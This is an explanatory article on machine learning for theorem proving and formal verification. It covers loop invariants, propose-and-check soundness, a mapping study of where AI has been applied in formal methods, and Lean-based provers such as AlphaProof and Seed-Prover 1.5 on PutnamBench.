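# Machine Learning for Theorem Proving and Formal Verification, and Whether It Can Support Guarantees about AI Systems

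## What does a machine-checked proof establish, and what can machine learning add?

Formal verification means proving that a system, such as a program, circuit or communication protocol, meets a precise statement of what it should do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. It is part of formal methods, which includes all techniques for describing systems in mathematical language and reasoning about them rigorously. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) traces the idea to Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others, who worked out in the 1960s how to use logic to reason about what a program does. Formal verification remained mostly theoretical for decades because even small proofs took so much human effort. Proofs still take a lot of effort today. In published projects, the proof is often three to ten times as long as the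 code, and large projects can occupy experts for years.

Machine learning is now taking over part of that work. Learned models generate candidate proofs, and conventional software checks them. Some researchers hope the same tools could one day support guarantees about AI systems.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a program it usually has two parts: a precondition, which says what the program may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which says what must hold when it finishes. The postcondition of a sorting routine might be that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. (Leave out the second half, and a routine that always returns an empty list meets the specification.)

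A test checks a program's result on one input. Dijkstra argued in *On the reliability of programs* that debugging is an inadequate way to get correct programs and that programmers must prove them correct. He is better known for saying that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds Dijkstra's own qualification that trying every input is a proof when a function has finitely many. That works for a function of one byte, which has 256 possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸, which is too many to try, and a function of arbitrary whole numbers has infinitely many, so a proof for either has to reason about all the inputs at once.

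A verification tool is sound if it never accepts a false claim as proved. A tool that rejected every claim would be sound but useless, so people want sound tools that also often succeed in proving true claims.

seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware on behalf of all the others), illustrates how much a successful proof can cover. According to the seL4 project, its proofs imply that the kernel is free of buffer overflows, null-pointer dereferences, memory leaks and other classes of common error. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the confidentiality proof, which shows that secrets do not leak, holds only for the channels that appear in the mathematical model of the hardware. The model does not include timing channels, through which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

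Anyone who receives a machine-checked proof has to ask separately whether the proof is valid, whether it proves the statement people wanted, and whether the formal model matches the real system. The checker verifies only the proof's validity.

### The main branches

In interactive theorem proving, a user builds a proof with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The user states a theorem as a goal and then issues tactics, commands that either finish the goal or break it into simpler ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean turns the finished script into a fully explicit proof, which a small component called the kernel checks. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists the Four Colour Theorem and the verification of seL4 and the CompCert C compiler among the results people have proved interactively,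 and notes how much time and expertise they took.

Automatic theorem provers search for proofs without a person's help. Programs such as E and Vampire derive consequences from the axioms until they reach a proof or a refutation, or run out of time. Such a system can in principle solve any solvable problem eventually, but *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) explains that in practice the number of possible steps becomes unmanageably large long before then.

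A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. SMT solvers do the same for formulas that also involve integers, arrays and other kinds of data. To prove a claim, a verification tool gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values can make the negation true, the claim always holds.

Model checking searches the states that a system can reach for one that violates a property. For a set of traffic lights, a model checker might search for a reachable state in which two crossing roads both have green. Such a state is a counterexample, and if the checker searches every reachable state without finding one, the property holds. Symbolic variants describe large groups of states by formulas, so they can handle systems with very many or even infinitely many states, though they lose some precision.

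*Application of AI to formal methods* (Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor, 2024) uses "synthesis" to mean creating all or part of a formal model automatically. A tool might turn requirements in ordinary English into a model, or repair a model that violates a property. Another task of this kind is finding invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that every step of the system preserves.

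Auto-active verification falls between the automatic and interactive styles. The programmer writes ordinary code with annotations (preconditions, postconditions, invariants and intermediate claims), and the tool turns these into logical formulas, called proof obligations, which it passes to an SMT solver. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works this way. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny and verified it, and that the engine now handles a billion calls per second. But the solver can fail to prove even simple true claims without help, so a failed proof attempt is weak evidence that a claim is false. *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (Ciobâcă, Mercas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that x(x + 1) is always even. With Dafny's default settings, the solver fails to prove this until the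 programmer splits it into the cases of even and odd x and spells out the factor of 2 in each.

### One loop and three checks

Tan introduces Dafny with a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
s := 0;  i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The precondition is that n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2. Because n has no upper limit, the loop can run any number of times, and no tool can follow every run to its end. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) explains that an invariant replaces reasoning about an unbounded number of passes through the loop with three finite checks.

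In the notation that Hoare introduced, {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before the code S runs, then Q holds afterwards. For a loop "while B do S" with precondition P and postcondition Q, an invariant I has to satisfy

P ⇒ I,  {I and B} S {I},  (I and not B) ⇒ Q.

Suppose a language model proposes the invariant "s = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n". The verifier then checks three things.

- Start: before the first pass s = 0 and i = 0. The formula gives 0 · 1/2 = 0, and 0 is at most n because n is a natural number.
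- Step: assume that the invariant holds and that i < n, so that another pass begins. The pass raises i to i + 1 and adds i + 1 to s. The new s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. And since i was a whole number below n, i + 1 is at most n.
- Exit: when the loop stops, i < n is false. The invariant says that i is at most n, so i = n, and s = n(n + 1)/2.

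All three pass, and the postcondition holds for every n. Dafny requires separate evidence that the loop stops. A quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever provides it, and here n − i is such a quantity.

Suppose the model proposes s = i² instead. The start check passes, since 0 = 0². The step from i = 0 to i = 1 also works, because s becomes 1, which is 1². From i = 1 to i = 2, the loop adds 2, so s becomes 3, but the proposal requires 4. An SMT solver finds this failure by searching for values that satisfy the proposal before a pass and violate it afterwards, such as i = 1, s = 1, n = 2. A tester who tried only n = 0 and n = 1 would have seen results that match n².

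The exit check alone would have missed the error. Suppose someone claimed that the program returns n² and offered "s = i² and i is at most n" as the invariant. At the exit, i = n, so s = n² follows. Only the step check prevents this false invariant from proving a false theorem.

A proposed invariant can be true but useless for the proof. If the model leaves out "i is at most n", the start and step checks still pass, but at the exit the verifier can establish only that i is at least n, which does not determine s. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports ChatGPT-4o making this mistake. In a small C program, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass moves a variable a up or down by one. The task was to prove that a ends between −m and m. The model's invariants were all true, but they omitted the upper bound on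 j. When the researchers told it only that the invariants were too weak, it replaced one of them with the desired conclusion, that a lies between −m and m. An invariant often has to be stronger than the property it is used to prove, and this one fails the step check because it allows a = m in the middle of the loop, when one more pass could take a to m + 1.

The proof about the sum also applies only to arithmetic on whole numbers with no upper limit. If a programmer rewrites the loop in a language where s is a signed 32-bit integer, then at n = 65,536 the true sum is 2,147,516,416, which is more than s can hold. The proof is still valid, but its model of arithmetic no longer matches the arithmetic the program uses.

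### Propose and check

None of the three checks depended on where the invariant came from, so machine learning could supply it. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve at a task by finding patterns in data. In supervised learning, the data are examples with answers attached, such as unfinished proofs paired with the tactic a person used next. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and in the process learns to write code, invariants and proofs.

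In propose and check (also called guess and check), a learned model suggests a proof, an invariant or some other certificate, and a separate sound tool accepts or rejects it. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves a small theorem about why this is safe. A model is given a program and a target property, and proposes a candidate invariant. A verifier then checks whether the candidate holds on every run of the program, and whether the target holds on every run, assuming the candidate. Each check returns "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

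If the verifier proves the candidate, and also proves the target assuming the candidate, the target is true, because an assumption that holds on every run excludes none of them. If the verifier refutes the target under that assumption, the target is false even if the candidate is wrong, because an assumption can only remove runs, so any violation that remains is real. In every other case the method draws no conclusion. A bad candidate can therefore waste the verifier's time but can't cause a wrong verdict.

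The theorem holds only if the verifier is sound and the proposed invariant leaves the program unchanged. Wei and colleagues therefore reject any candidate that contains an assignment.

Learned models can also work inside a prover, choosing which facts to use or which step to try next. Blaauwbroek and colleagues observe that such choices typically affect a prover's efficiency but not its correctness, so the same protection applies.

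Li, Yan and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, by now an old model, five times on each of 460 C programs. It found a sufficient invariant in 2,141 of the 2,300 runs. The first proposal passed in 58.8% of those successes, and the rest needed at least one round of feedback. Each success cost about $0.038 on average, which is cheap, but the programs were short and had only one loop each.

Wei and colleagues used 866 longer programs, many with several loops, functions and arrays. The best model they tried, GPT-5.2, produced invariants that the verifier could confirm for 710 of them. Most of the leading models' failures were timeouts, and few were caused by false invariants. When the researchers examined 50 timeouts by hand, they found only 7 wrong invariants; 19 were exact copies of the property to be proved, and another 9 were trivial. With a limit of 60 seconds, GPT-5.2's suggestions helped settle 21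 programs that the conventional verifier could not settle alone. With 500 seconds the gain fell to one program, so in that experiment the model mostly made verification faster.

At the high end, Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, generated as many as 25,600 candidates for its hardest problems. The checker discards the failures, so nobody has to read them, but generating and checking them still takes computing power. Because the checker's verdicts are automatic and exact, they can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where rejected attempts help train a better model.

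### Two directions of work

All of this work uses AI to help with verification. Other work, in what Stock and colleagues call "the other direction", uses formal methods to verify AI systems. The two share so much vocabulary that when Stock and colleagues searched for papers on one, they kept finding papers on the other.

The two cases differ in what the proof is about. In the loop example, the proof is about a four-line program, and the language model isn't involved when that program runs. An accepted proof would be just as strong if the model were biased or wrong nine times in ten. When a neural network steers a car, the network itself is what runs, so a proof has to cover its behaviour on every input the specification allows. Somebody must also write that specification, and "stops for pedestrians" is harder to express mathematically than "returns the sum of the numbers from 1 to n", which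 takes one line.

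## Which parts of formal verification has AI been applied to, and why mostly theorem proving?

Researchers have applied AI to most branches of formal verification, but very unevenly. In a 2025 mapping study in *Empirical Software Engineering*, Stock and colleagues examined 189 papers from 2019 to 2023 that used AI to help with formal methods, and found 85 on theorem proving and 18 on model checking. They counted what people had worked on and did not judge the quality of the work.

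### How Stock and colleagues counted

In the last quarter of 2023, the researchers searched IEEE, Scopus, ACM and Web of Science. The query "formal methods & artificial intelligence" returned thousands of papers, many of them irrelevant, and they worried that it would also miss relevant ones. People who work with the B method (a formal modelling language) tend to write "B method" rather than "formal method", and authors who train a neural network often name the network without mentioning AI. So the researchers listed specific terms for each side and looked for papers with at least one term from each list in the title, abstract and keywords.

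This gave 1,492 papers. Two of the researchers independently screened all of them, mostly by title, and kept 89. They then looked up the papers that these 89 cited and the papers that cited them, and did the same for the papers they found. After five rounds they had 540 papers and were finding no new ones. A second screening left 457, the oldest from 1972. The original search supplied at most 89 of these, so at least four in five came from following citations.

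That was still too many to analyse in detail, so the researchers kept only the 191 papers from 2019 onwards. Two of these only published data, and the analysis covers the other 189.

### What the papers were about

| Branch | Papers, 2019–2023 | Share of the 189 | New public data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 85 | 45% | 15 |
| SAT solving | 45 | 24% | 1 |
| Synthesis | 19 | 10% | 3 |
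| Model checking | 18 | 10% | 1 |
| SMT solving | 13 | 7% | 1 |
| Other | 9 | 5% | 0 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and the data sets include those from the two data-only papers.)

Within theorem proving, the most popular topic was choosing which facts to use. A library of formal mathematics can hold many thousands of theorems, but a given proof needs only a few of them. In premise selection, a learned model scores each fact by its likely relevance to the goal, and the prover receives only the facts with the highest scores. Axiom selection is the same task for axioms. Clause selection happens during the search, when the prover chooses which of its derived formulas to work on next. These three tasks made up 27 of the 85 papers. Another 21 were about searching for proofs and 18 about generating them.

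Stock and colleagues classed 74 of the 85 as fully automatic theorem proving and only 10 as interactive, although people verified seL4 and CompCert interactively. But they use "automatic" loosely. Their supplement lists HOList, a training environment built on the proof assistant HOL Light, as automatic, so the label seems to mean that the learned system works without a person's help, whatever prover it uses.

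Eight of the synthesis papers generated models or specifications, seven looked for invariants, three repaired faulty models and one wrote annotations for Java programs.

Nearly all of the 189 papers rely on propose and check. The exceptions are five papers on SAT, in which a model directly predicts whether a formula can be satisfied. If the model predicts that it can, a solver can search for values that satisfy it, and anyone can check them. If the model predicts that it can't, there are no values to check, even though this is the answer that would prove the claim, since the formula is the claim's negation. A tool that relied on such predictions would be unsound even if only one in a thousand were wrong.

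Stock and colleagues suspect that such estimates are more useful to people outside formal methods. Inside a solver, though, a wrong prediction only wastes time. *ML + FV = ♡?* (Amrani, Lúcio and Bibal, 2018) describes a system that predicts whether part of a formula is satisfiable and uses the prediction to decide which value the solver should try first.

Stock and colleagues also sorted the 189 papers by what they contributed. The largest group, with 118 papers, was "methodologies", which implement and test an idea for applying AI to a formal problem. Another 29 papers made several contributions, and 20 of those included a methodology, so 138 papers tested a new method. Only two papers were case studies, which apply a method to a real-world problem. Two were benchmarks, and two were "approaches", which describe a general idea without testing it.

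Those last two figures depend on how Stock and colleagues define their categories. They call a paper a benchmark if it tests an existing tool or method. They count papers that publish new problem sets as training data, so there were more than two problem sets. "Approach" is their category for untested ideas, so that figure doesn't measure how many papers proved theorems about learned tools. Still, if only two papers in five years were mainly about testing other people's work, nobody can know very well which methods work best.

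Stock and colleagues take this as a sign that the field is immature, since researchers would compare solutions more often if robust ones existed. They also offer another explanation, which could also be true, that conferences expect every paper to present something new and evaluate it.

### Limits of the count

The number of papers on a topic measures research effort, so 85 papers on theorem proving could mean that machine learning works well there or that the problem is hard enough to need many attempts.

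The data for 2023 are also incomplete. Stock and colleagues found 51 papers from 2022 but only 21 from 2023, because they searched before the year was over. They also left out preprints and other work that hadn't been peer-reviewed.

This matters most for language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about a year before the search. Stock and colleagues put language models under natural language processing, which was the main technique in 16 papers, none of them from 2023. Only two of the papers they list as combining several techniques use large language models. They suspected that more such studies had yet to be published. We therefore can't learn much from the 189 papers about the tools people use now.

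Stock and colleagues also found no work on auto-active verification, the style Dafny uses. The closest paper in their tables is the one on Java annotations.

Stock and colleagues kept only papers from 2019 to 2023, which probably makes model checking look more neglected than it was over the field's whole history. Six of the 18 papers on model checking used evolutionary algorithms, which start from a random population of candidate solutions and improve it by mutation and selection. In model checking, a candidate might be a path through the system, and the algorithm searches for one that reaches an error. While assembling their initial set of 457 papers, Stock and colleagues noticed many older ones of this kind, which they dropped because of their age. They don't break down the full 457 by branch, so their finding that AI has mostly been applied to theorem proving covers only those five years.

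The search method could also have biased the results. One of the search terms was "premise selection", which turned out to be part of the largest topic. Following citations also works better for authors who often cite each other than for scattered authors who don't know of each other's work. Stock and colleagues are confident that five rounds of following citations made up for the narrow query. Either problem seems unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as 85 to 18, since "model checking" was a search term too.

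### Before 2019 and after 2023

Amrani and colleagues did their search in September 2017 and checked the references of the main papers the following January. They kept 168 papers, of which 53 applied machine learning to a specific verification problem. Their summary table has 20 entries for SAT and SMT solving, 14 for theorem proving, 14 for static analysis and 5 for model checking. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, and here it included work on detecting Android malware. Stock and colleagues have no matching category, so the fairest comparison leaves it out:

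| Branch | Amrani and colleagues (to early 2018) | Stock and colleagues (2019–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT and SMT solving | 20 of 39 (51%) | 58 of 161 (36%) |
| Theorem proving | 14 of 39 (36%) | 85 of 161 (53%) |
| Model checking | 5 of 39 (13%) | 18 of 161 (11%) |

By these figures, theorem proving overtook solving, and model checking was always last. Half of the 14 entries for theorem proving were already about selecting facts.

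But Amrani and colleagues were looking for representative examples, not every paper, and they stopped after ten pages of results from each search engine. They also left out eight papers on L* because they couldn't decide whether it counts as machine learning. L* is an algorithm that works out a small state machine describing how a component behaves, and model checking can use it to verify a large system one part at a time. Including those papers would have given model checking 13 entries and theorem proving 14. With numbers this small, whether model checking looks neglected can depend on how machine learning is defined.

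They also recorded whether each work claimed to improve on the best existing results. Ten of the 14 theorem-proving entries did, as did four of the five model-checking entries. The claims are self-reported, and people seldom publish failures, but the counts don't support the idea that researchers avoided model checking because early attempts went badly.

The concentration on theorem proving may have started to weaken by 2022. According to the supplement by Stock and colleagues, theorem proving accounted for 21 of 39 papers in 2021 (54%) and 18 of 51 in 2022 (35%). Model checking and synthesis together rose from 4 of 47 papers in 2020 to 14 of 51 in 2022. With so few papers a year, these changes could be chance, and Stock and colleagues warn that five years may be too short to reveal a trend.

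The most useful count for later years comes from Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026). They looked for peer-reviewed work that uses large language models to automate model checking or to write the models it requires. From 1,193 search results they selected 34 papers, published between 2022 and April 2026. To get even that many, they had to include papers on UML and SysML, two languages for diagramming software and systems that are less precise than a formal model.

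Only seven of the 34 papers that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed generate formal models for a model checker, and only one of those produces Markov decision processes, which describe systems whose actions have uncertain outcomes. They conclude that using language models to automate model checking is still "largely unexplored". Most of the 34 papers date from 2025, so interest is growing from a low level.

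Newcomb and Ochoa didn't search for theorem proving, so we can't estimate its share from their review. We can't estimate it from the other recent reviews either. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) cover how language models help people write formal specifications. *A dual perspective review on large language models and code verification* covers language models as verification tools and the verification of code they write. Jansari, Toxtli Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Scientific Discovery Using Large Language Models*, cover mathematics. Because the reviews differ in scope, adding their counts together wouldn't give shares comparable to those of Stock and colleagues.

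Work on model checking is therefore still scarce in 2026, at least among peer-reviewed papers that use language models. Theorem proving may well still lead, but none of these reviews measures by how much. Code verification has probably grown the most, since Stock and colleagues found hardly any work on it in 2023 and it now has its own review.

### Why theorem proving?

The best-supported explanation is that theorem proving had large libraries of existing proofs to learn from. A formal proof records which earlier facts it depends on, so each proof in a library is a training example for premise selection, the task of choosing which facts to use to prove a goal. Nobody has to label these examples by hand.

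Stock and colleagues found that 124 of the 189 papers used data from outside sources. The Mizar library, a collection of formalised mathematics, was used most often, with 23 uses. TPTP, a set of problems for automatic provers, had 7, and the library of the proof assistant Isabelle had 5. Outside theorem proving, no collection had more than 5 uses. Stock and colleagues say that theorem proving and SAT solving, the two branches with the most papers, have public data sets, while the other branches have very few.

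The popularity of theorem proving seems to have led to its new data sets, not the other way round. Theorem proving has 15 of the 21 new data sets, two of which came from data-only papers. The other 13 came from 85 papers, a rate of about 15%. The rate for synthesis was similar, with 3 from 19 papers, or about 16%. So researchers in theorem proving weren't especially likely to publish data; there were just more of them.

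But the older libraries came long before the papers in question. For example, MPTP, a version of the Mizar library prepared for automatic provers, dates from 2003. Amrani and colleagues also report that, where such data were missing, several groups tried to train models to do static analysis directly, and that all of them found they would need enough examples for every property they wanted to check, including programs that violate it.

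If libraries are the main reason, then much of the work on theorem proving is work on mathematics. Mizar's theorems are mathematical, and a model that learns to choose facts about topology hasn't necessarily learned anything useful about operating systems. Stock and colleagues make the related point that formal models of real systems involve complicated data types and need sophisticated reasoning.

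A prover gives an automatic right-or-wrong verdict, which makes a good training signal. This is another common explanation for the focus on theorem proving, and it may help explain why machine-learning researchers like formal verification. But it doesn't explain why they prefer theorem proving to the other branches, because model checkers and SAT solvers give equally clear verdicts.

If a proof checker's verdicts were what attracted people to theorem proving, reinforcement learning should be much more common there than elsewhere, because it needs a reward and so depends most on such a signal. By the supplement's figures, it was only slightly more common, as the main technique in 16 of the 85 papers on theorem proving (19%) and 16 of the 104 on everything else (15%). In premise selection, the most popular topic, it was the main technique in only 2 of 27 papers. This test is crude, because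 supervised learning can use a checker's verdicts too, and the signal has probably become more important since 2023 as reinforcement learning has spread to language models. But for the years that Stock and colleagues counted, existing proofs seem to have been the bigger attraction.

Provers also had convenient places to put a learned model. A theorem prover or SAT solver constantly chooses which fact to use or which variable to try next, and programmers had already written rules of thumb for these choices. A researcher can replace one rule with a learned model and leave the rest of the program alone. Amrani and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in theorem proving and SAT solving. In model checking, they found no machine learning inside the core algorithm, only work that helped find counterexamples sooner or filter out false ones. In the supplement, nine of the ten papers that mainly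 improved an existing tool were about theorem proving, and one was about SAT. These findings are decent evidence that theorem provers were easier to extend, but researchers may just not have tried very hard with model checkers.

Stock and colleagues suggest that more researchers work on theorem proving and SAT solving because these areas also matter to people outside formal methods. Mathematicians are the obvious example for theorem proving. This explanation is plausible, but it's a conjecture, and Stock and colleagues say that confirming it would require checking those researchers' backgrounds.

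The venues where the papers appeared give this explanation some indirect support. Of the 191 papers, 94 appeared at venues focused on AI and 40 at venues focused on formal methods, with some venues counting as both. Stock and colleagues conclude that the AI side is driving the work, and suggest that formal-methods researchers may be hesitant or may think that AI isn't mature enough. But they don't break the venues down by branch. The венues would fit the explanation if papers on theorem proving went mostly to AI conferences and those on model checking to formal-methods conferences, but they wouldn't explain the concentration if every branch had the same mix. Someone could check this by sorting the 191 references, which are public. Even then, a paper about a new neural network might go to an AI conference just because of its topic.

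Competitions could also have drawn researchers to theorem proving. Provers and SAT solvers compete in international contests, and Amrani and colleagues describe tools with learned components doing very well in them. MaLARea, which learns to select facts for the prover E, beat its competitors in contests on large theories. SATzilla did well by predicting which of many SAT algorithms would suit a given formula. These results are evidence that machine learning helped, but not that competition caused the concentration on theorem proving, since the contests might just have given people already working on it somewhere to show their work. Testing this would require comparing these contests with the ones for model checkers and program verifiers, which neither survey does.

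Investment is the explanation with the least evidence. Stock and colleagues recorded each paper's year, venue, technique and type of contribution, but not who funded it, so their data can't show whether investment drew researchers to theorem proving or came after they were already working on it. The current wave of companies that build AI provers can't explain earlier papers, since money raised in 2025, for example, can't have influenced a paper written in 2021. Their funding may still keep attention on theorem proving from now on.

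## How do AI theorem provers work, and how far have they got?

Most of the leading AI theorem provers write their proofs in Lean. They differ in how much the model writes before Lean checks it: a single tactic, a lemma (a smaller result that helps prove a theorem) or a complete proof. In July 2024, the best of them could solve one problem in a collection of 640 from a university mathematics competition. By August 2026, one prover had solved all 672 problems in an enlarged version of that collection.

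### Proving one step at a time

As we saw, Dafny's solver needs help to prove that x(x + 1) is always even. A step-by-step prover might prove the same fact in Lean as follows. A language model reads the goal and suggests several tactics. Lean runs each one and returns either an error or the goals that remain. The prover then picks one of the resulting states, gets more suggestions for it from the model, and continues until no goals are left.

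| Goal | Candidate step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: n(n + 1) is even | Calculate the answer | Error, because n has no fixed value |
| A | Use the fact that a product is even exactly when one of its factors is | Leaves goal B |
| B: n is even or n + 1 is even | Prove the left half | Leaves goal C |
| C: n is even | Anything | Fails, because C is false when n = 1 |
| B | Treat even n and odd n separately | Leaves goals D and E |
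| D: B, given that n is even | Prove the left half from what is given | Proved |
| E: B, given that n is odd | Prove the right half, since odd plus odd is even | Proved |

The error in the first row wastes almost no time. The step from B to C is a more serious mistake. Lean accepts it, because a proof that n is even would prove B, but no such proof exists, so the prover can waste a lot of time on C before it goes back to B and tries something else. After the split into cases, "prove the left half" is the right step for D, because D includes the assumption that n is even.

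The successful steps make up this proof:

```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  rw [Nat.even_mul]
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · left
    exact h
  · right
    exact h.add_odd odd_one
```

Real searches are much larger. With eight suggestions at every state, there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences of ten steps, or more than a billion. The prover therefore needs good suggestions and a good way to choose which state to work on next.

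Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The company published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how AlphaProof treats proving as a game. A position is the current goal and the facts proved so far, the moves are tactics, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

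The step from A to B used a particular fact from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems, so a prover needs premise selection to find the few that matter. (Here it could have ended the search at once, because Mathlib already contains the theorem we were proving.)

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that searches Mathlib by meaning. The search tool represents each theorem as a list of numbers, with similar lists for theorems of similar meaning, and returns the theorems whose lists are closest to the query's. The prover made about ten searches per attempt on graduate-level problems that rely heavily on Mathlib, but only one or two on competition problems. Later in training it searched less and solved more problems, which ByteDance takes as a sign that it had memorised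 some of the facts it used to look up.

### Writing and repairing whole proofs

A whole-proof model writes a complete script, usually after reasoning at length in ordinary language, and Lean then checks it. If the check fails, the model can use the error message to repair the proof. Suppose a model had written `left` instead of `right` near the end of the proof above. Lean would report that the goal there was "n is even" while the last line proves "n + 1 is even", and the model would have to change only one word.

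Another option is to make many attempts and keep any that Lean accepts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts would have about an 84% chance of solving the problem at least once in 184 attempts if the attempts were independent. In practice they aren't, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts don't help.

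Some of these models are open, so anyone can download and run them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses a pair of models to connect informal reasoning with Lean proofs, and Kimina-Prover alternates between ordinary language and snippets of Lean as it reasons.

The usual test for such provers is *PutnamBench*, which contains 672 problems, translated into Lean by hand, from the Putnam, North America's leading mathematics competition for undergraduates. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from January 2026, on which the open model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2, also open, had solved 86 with up to 184.

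ByteDance's researchers argue that step-by-step provers call Lean too often and that whole-proof models call it too rarely. Their prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, usually submits one lemma at a time to Lean. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the prover stores it and can use it again without rewriting it. The prover can also run Python programs, for example to test a claim on specific numbers. It can use these tools up to 28 times per attempt.

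### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A proof can run to thousands of lines of Lean, too many for a model to write in one go. Seed-Prover 1.5 therefore starts with a sketch, which states several lemmas without proof and derives the theorem from them. Lean lets a user put `sorry` where a proof is missing, so it can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. The prover can then work on all the lemmas in parallel.

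A sketch can pass this check and still be useless if it relies on a false lemma. For the theorem about n(n + 1), a model could propose the lemma "every natural number is even", which is false even though the theorem follows from it.

Seed-Prover 1.5 uses three models to deal with this:

1. One model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. A sketch model turns that proof into lemmas in Lean.
3. The Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma.

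If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch. If the prover can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system splits it into smaller ones and repeats the process until it has proved everything or reaches a depth limit.

ByteDance trained the sketch model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7, and R = −1 otherwise.

N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is the score from Lean's check of the sketch, and S_NL is a language model's rating of the sketch's quality. The rating depends partly on whether the lemmas are easier than the original theorem, and a single false lemma reduces it to −1. The language model can be wrong, but every lemma still needs a proof that Lean accepts.

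The Lean prover alone solved 359 of the 660 problems then in PutnamBench. The full system solved 581, using about ten days per problem on one H20, an Nvidia AI chip. Splitting theorems into lemmas probably accounts for much of that gain, but the two runs had different budgets, so we can't tell how much.

### Learning from Lean's verdicts

ByteDance also trained the Lean prover by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. Training then adjusts the model to raise the average, over all the tokens (words or parts of words) that it wrote, of

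min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) · A).

Here r is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, and A estimates how much better the attempt went than expected. When A is positive, as it usually is after a successful proof, training makes the token more likely. "Clip" keeps r between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, so raising the token's probability enough to push r past the upper limit brings no further gain. This limits how much one lucky proof can change the model.

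A model learns little from problems it always or never solves. ByteDance therefore tested an earlier version of the model on each training problem and removed the problems it had proved more than three times and those it couldn't prove with any kind of prompt.

Over more than 1,000 rounds of training, the success rate on the remaining problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and the average number of tool uses fell from about 15 to 10. The prover's longest attempts still earned negative scores on average.

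Most of this training needs a very large supply of problems stated in Lean, but not proofs written by people. AlphaProof's developers used autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. They trained a version of Google's Gemini model to do this and gave it about a million problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of formal problems used in training at 80 million.

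Some of the translations will be wrong, but AlphaProof can still learn from them because it tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. For example, if the translator leaves out the word "positive", the result is a different problem and may be false, but AlphaProof can still train on it. The same mistake would make the proof useless to someone who wants the answer to the original problem.

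AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem. It generates variations of the problem, tries to prove them, and learns from its successes until it can prove the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this test-time reinforcement learning. Mathematicians who are stuck often work on simpler or related problems first, and this method automates that process.

Google DeepMind used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand. Its AlphaProof system solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Prominent mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, marked the solutions.

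The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also needed a lot of computing power. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench using about 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

### General-purpose agents

Developers usually train specialised provers on one version of Mathlib, so the provers can fail when a later version renames a definition. Specialised training can also make them worse at other things, such as using tools or working with a person. The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model access to Lean and let it work as an agent, choosing when to search the library, write code or run the checker.

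The PutnamBench leaderboard from January 2026 suggests that such agents need time to work on a problem. GPT-5, limited to ten uses of its tools, solved 28 problems. Ax-Prover, which used its tools about 100 times per problem, solved 91 with one attempt at each. But the two differed in other ways, which may also explain the gap.

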